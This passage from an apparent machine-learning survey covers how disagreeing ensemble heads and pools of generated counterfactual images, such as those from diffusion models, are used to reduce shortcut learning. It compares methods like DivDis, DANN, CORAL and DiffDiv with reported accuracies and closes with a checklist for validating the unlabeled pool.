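The penalty can also erase the ambiguity. If it worked perfectly, the features of source and pool inputs would have identical distributions, so any two heads that agreed on all source inputs would also agree on all pool inputs. To make the features match, the network would have to represent a cow on sand like an ordinary cow or an ordinary camel, which would discard information about either the background or the animal.

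A weaker penalty still allows the heads to disagree on some of the pool. Their disagreement rate on the pool can exceed their rate on the source data by at most the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the heads agree on all the source data, they can therefore disagree on a tenth of the pool only if this distance is at least 0.1. The penalty should remove the differences due to the camera and keep those due to new combinations, but a general penalty doesn't distinguish between them. Matching might work better if the developer could first pair source and pool images that show the same combination, but this again requires knowing which features are combined.

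Lee and colleagues' comparison on the tumor dataset Camelyon17 is indirect evidence, but it gives no reason to expect that matching alone would solve the problem. CORAL, which matches the correlations between features, reached 77.9% accuracy, and DANN, which trains features that make an image's source hard to identify, reached 68.4%. Both were well below DivDis's 90.4%. The results of the two matching methods varied a lot between runs, and neither method trains disagreeing heads, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well a method that combines matching with disagreement would work.

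### Generating the missing examples

When the pool contains no decorrelating examples, resampling and filtering have none to select, but a developer can try to generate some. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images like its training images. The method, DiffDiv, trains the diffusion model on the source data alone, generates 3,000 images and uses them as the pool.

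Diffusion models that have seen only correlated features can still produce new combinations of them. Early in training they generate many new combinations, but the images are too poor to use. Late in training they reproduce the source data almost perfectly, including the correlation, so a pool generated then would have a mix rate near zero. The useful stage is in between, at around 20 passes through the data for colored shapes, 800 for one set of faces and 1,000 for another.

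The experiments trained ensembles of 100 networks with five diversification losses. After ordinary training, every network relied on the shortcut. The table shows the largest share of networks that any one loss moved to another feature.

| Dataset | Shortcut | With real decorrelated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | Color | 16% | 11% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 38% | 23% |
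| CelebA | Pale skin | 14% | 9% |

The generated images did fairly well compared with real ones, but most networks kept using the shortcut with either kind. With DivDis's mutual information and generated images, only 6%, 2% and 0% of the networks moved away from the shortcut. Accuracy on images like the source data also usually fell. On CelebA, the loss that moved 9% of the networks away from the shortcut lowered average accuracy from 85.7% to 65.0%. A person may need only one good network out of 100, but that network has to be accurate, and finding it takes more labels than choosing between two heads.

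The DiffDiv experiments also used real decorrelated images to choose the weight of the diversification loss, although the method's design suggests it shouldn't need them. A developer who had such images could use them as the pool. The paper proposes finding the useful training stage by looking for high diversity with little loss of accuracy, which would not require decorrelated images.

More recent methods mostly edit a feature that the developer has already named. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) changes the view from which an X-ray appears to have been taken, then adds the edited images to the labeled training data. Under the strongest bias, this reduced measured reliance on the view from 0.593 with no correction to 0.115. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and disease did not keep reliance near its unbiased level, so duplication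 may also fail to correct a pool. The edits rely on strong causal assumptions, at least one of which probably does not hold in real data.

*DynaCF* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models, which score language models' answers. It edits surface features such as length and formatting, and discards an edited answer if too little of the original wording is left or, for some kinds of task, if a number has changed. Similar checks would be useful for any generated pool, but they can't reveal a shortcut missing from the developer's list.

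Generated examples can also introduce a new shortcut. *LGCount* (2026), which trains networks to count objects, joins two photographs to create images with two kinds of object. The visible seam helps predict the answer but has nothing to do with the objects, so the method adds a second kind of image in which a generator replaces only the objects. In disagreement training, a similar flaw around a pasted cow would let one head reverse its answers on every edited image. Editing some ordinary combinations in the same way would make the flaw less informative.

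*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains a diverse ensemble without a separate unlabeled set, which avoids the problem of a badly composed pool. But when the spurious correlation is complete, the source data contain no examples that break it, so a developer would still need such examples from elsewhere to choose between the resulting classifiers.

### Checks before trusting the heads

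A developer can catch many of these problems with a few checks, most of which are cheap:

1. **Remove exact copies of source inputs.** In the earlier example, 1,600 copies lowered the mix rate of a 400-image pool from 0.5 to 0.1.
2. **Label about 100 random pool inputs and count an ordinary classifier's errors.** If there are none, look for more informative inputs before training. At a mix rate of 0.01, about half of all batches of 64 contain no decorrelating example.
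3. **Match the method to the estimated rate.** Both Benoit and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis did best near 0.5 and D-BAT near 1. For lower rates, use ACE with a bound slightly below the estimate, since a bound of 0.5 did poorly at rates of 0.1 and 0.25.
4. **If using ACE, train with several bounds and compare validation losses.** A sharp rise suggests that the bound is too high. A flat curve doesn't prove that it is valid, because heads that disagree about a camera can also keep the loss low.
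5. **Check where the disputed inputs come from.** If most share a camera, hospital or date, the heads may have learned to recognize that source. In the camera example, they reached zero mutual information without learning anything about animals.
6. **Look for disputes in both directions.** In the CelebA-CC pool with a mix rate of 0.1, only 0.2% of the images show blond men, so disputes about them may be missing entirely.
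7. **Don't treat agreement as proof that the labels are clear.** When the mix rate is zero, two heads can agree on the whole pool however ambiguous the concept is.
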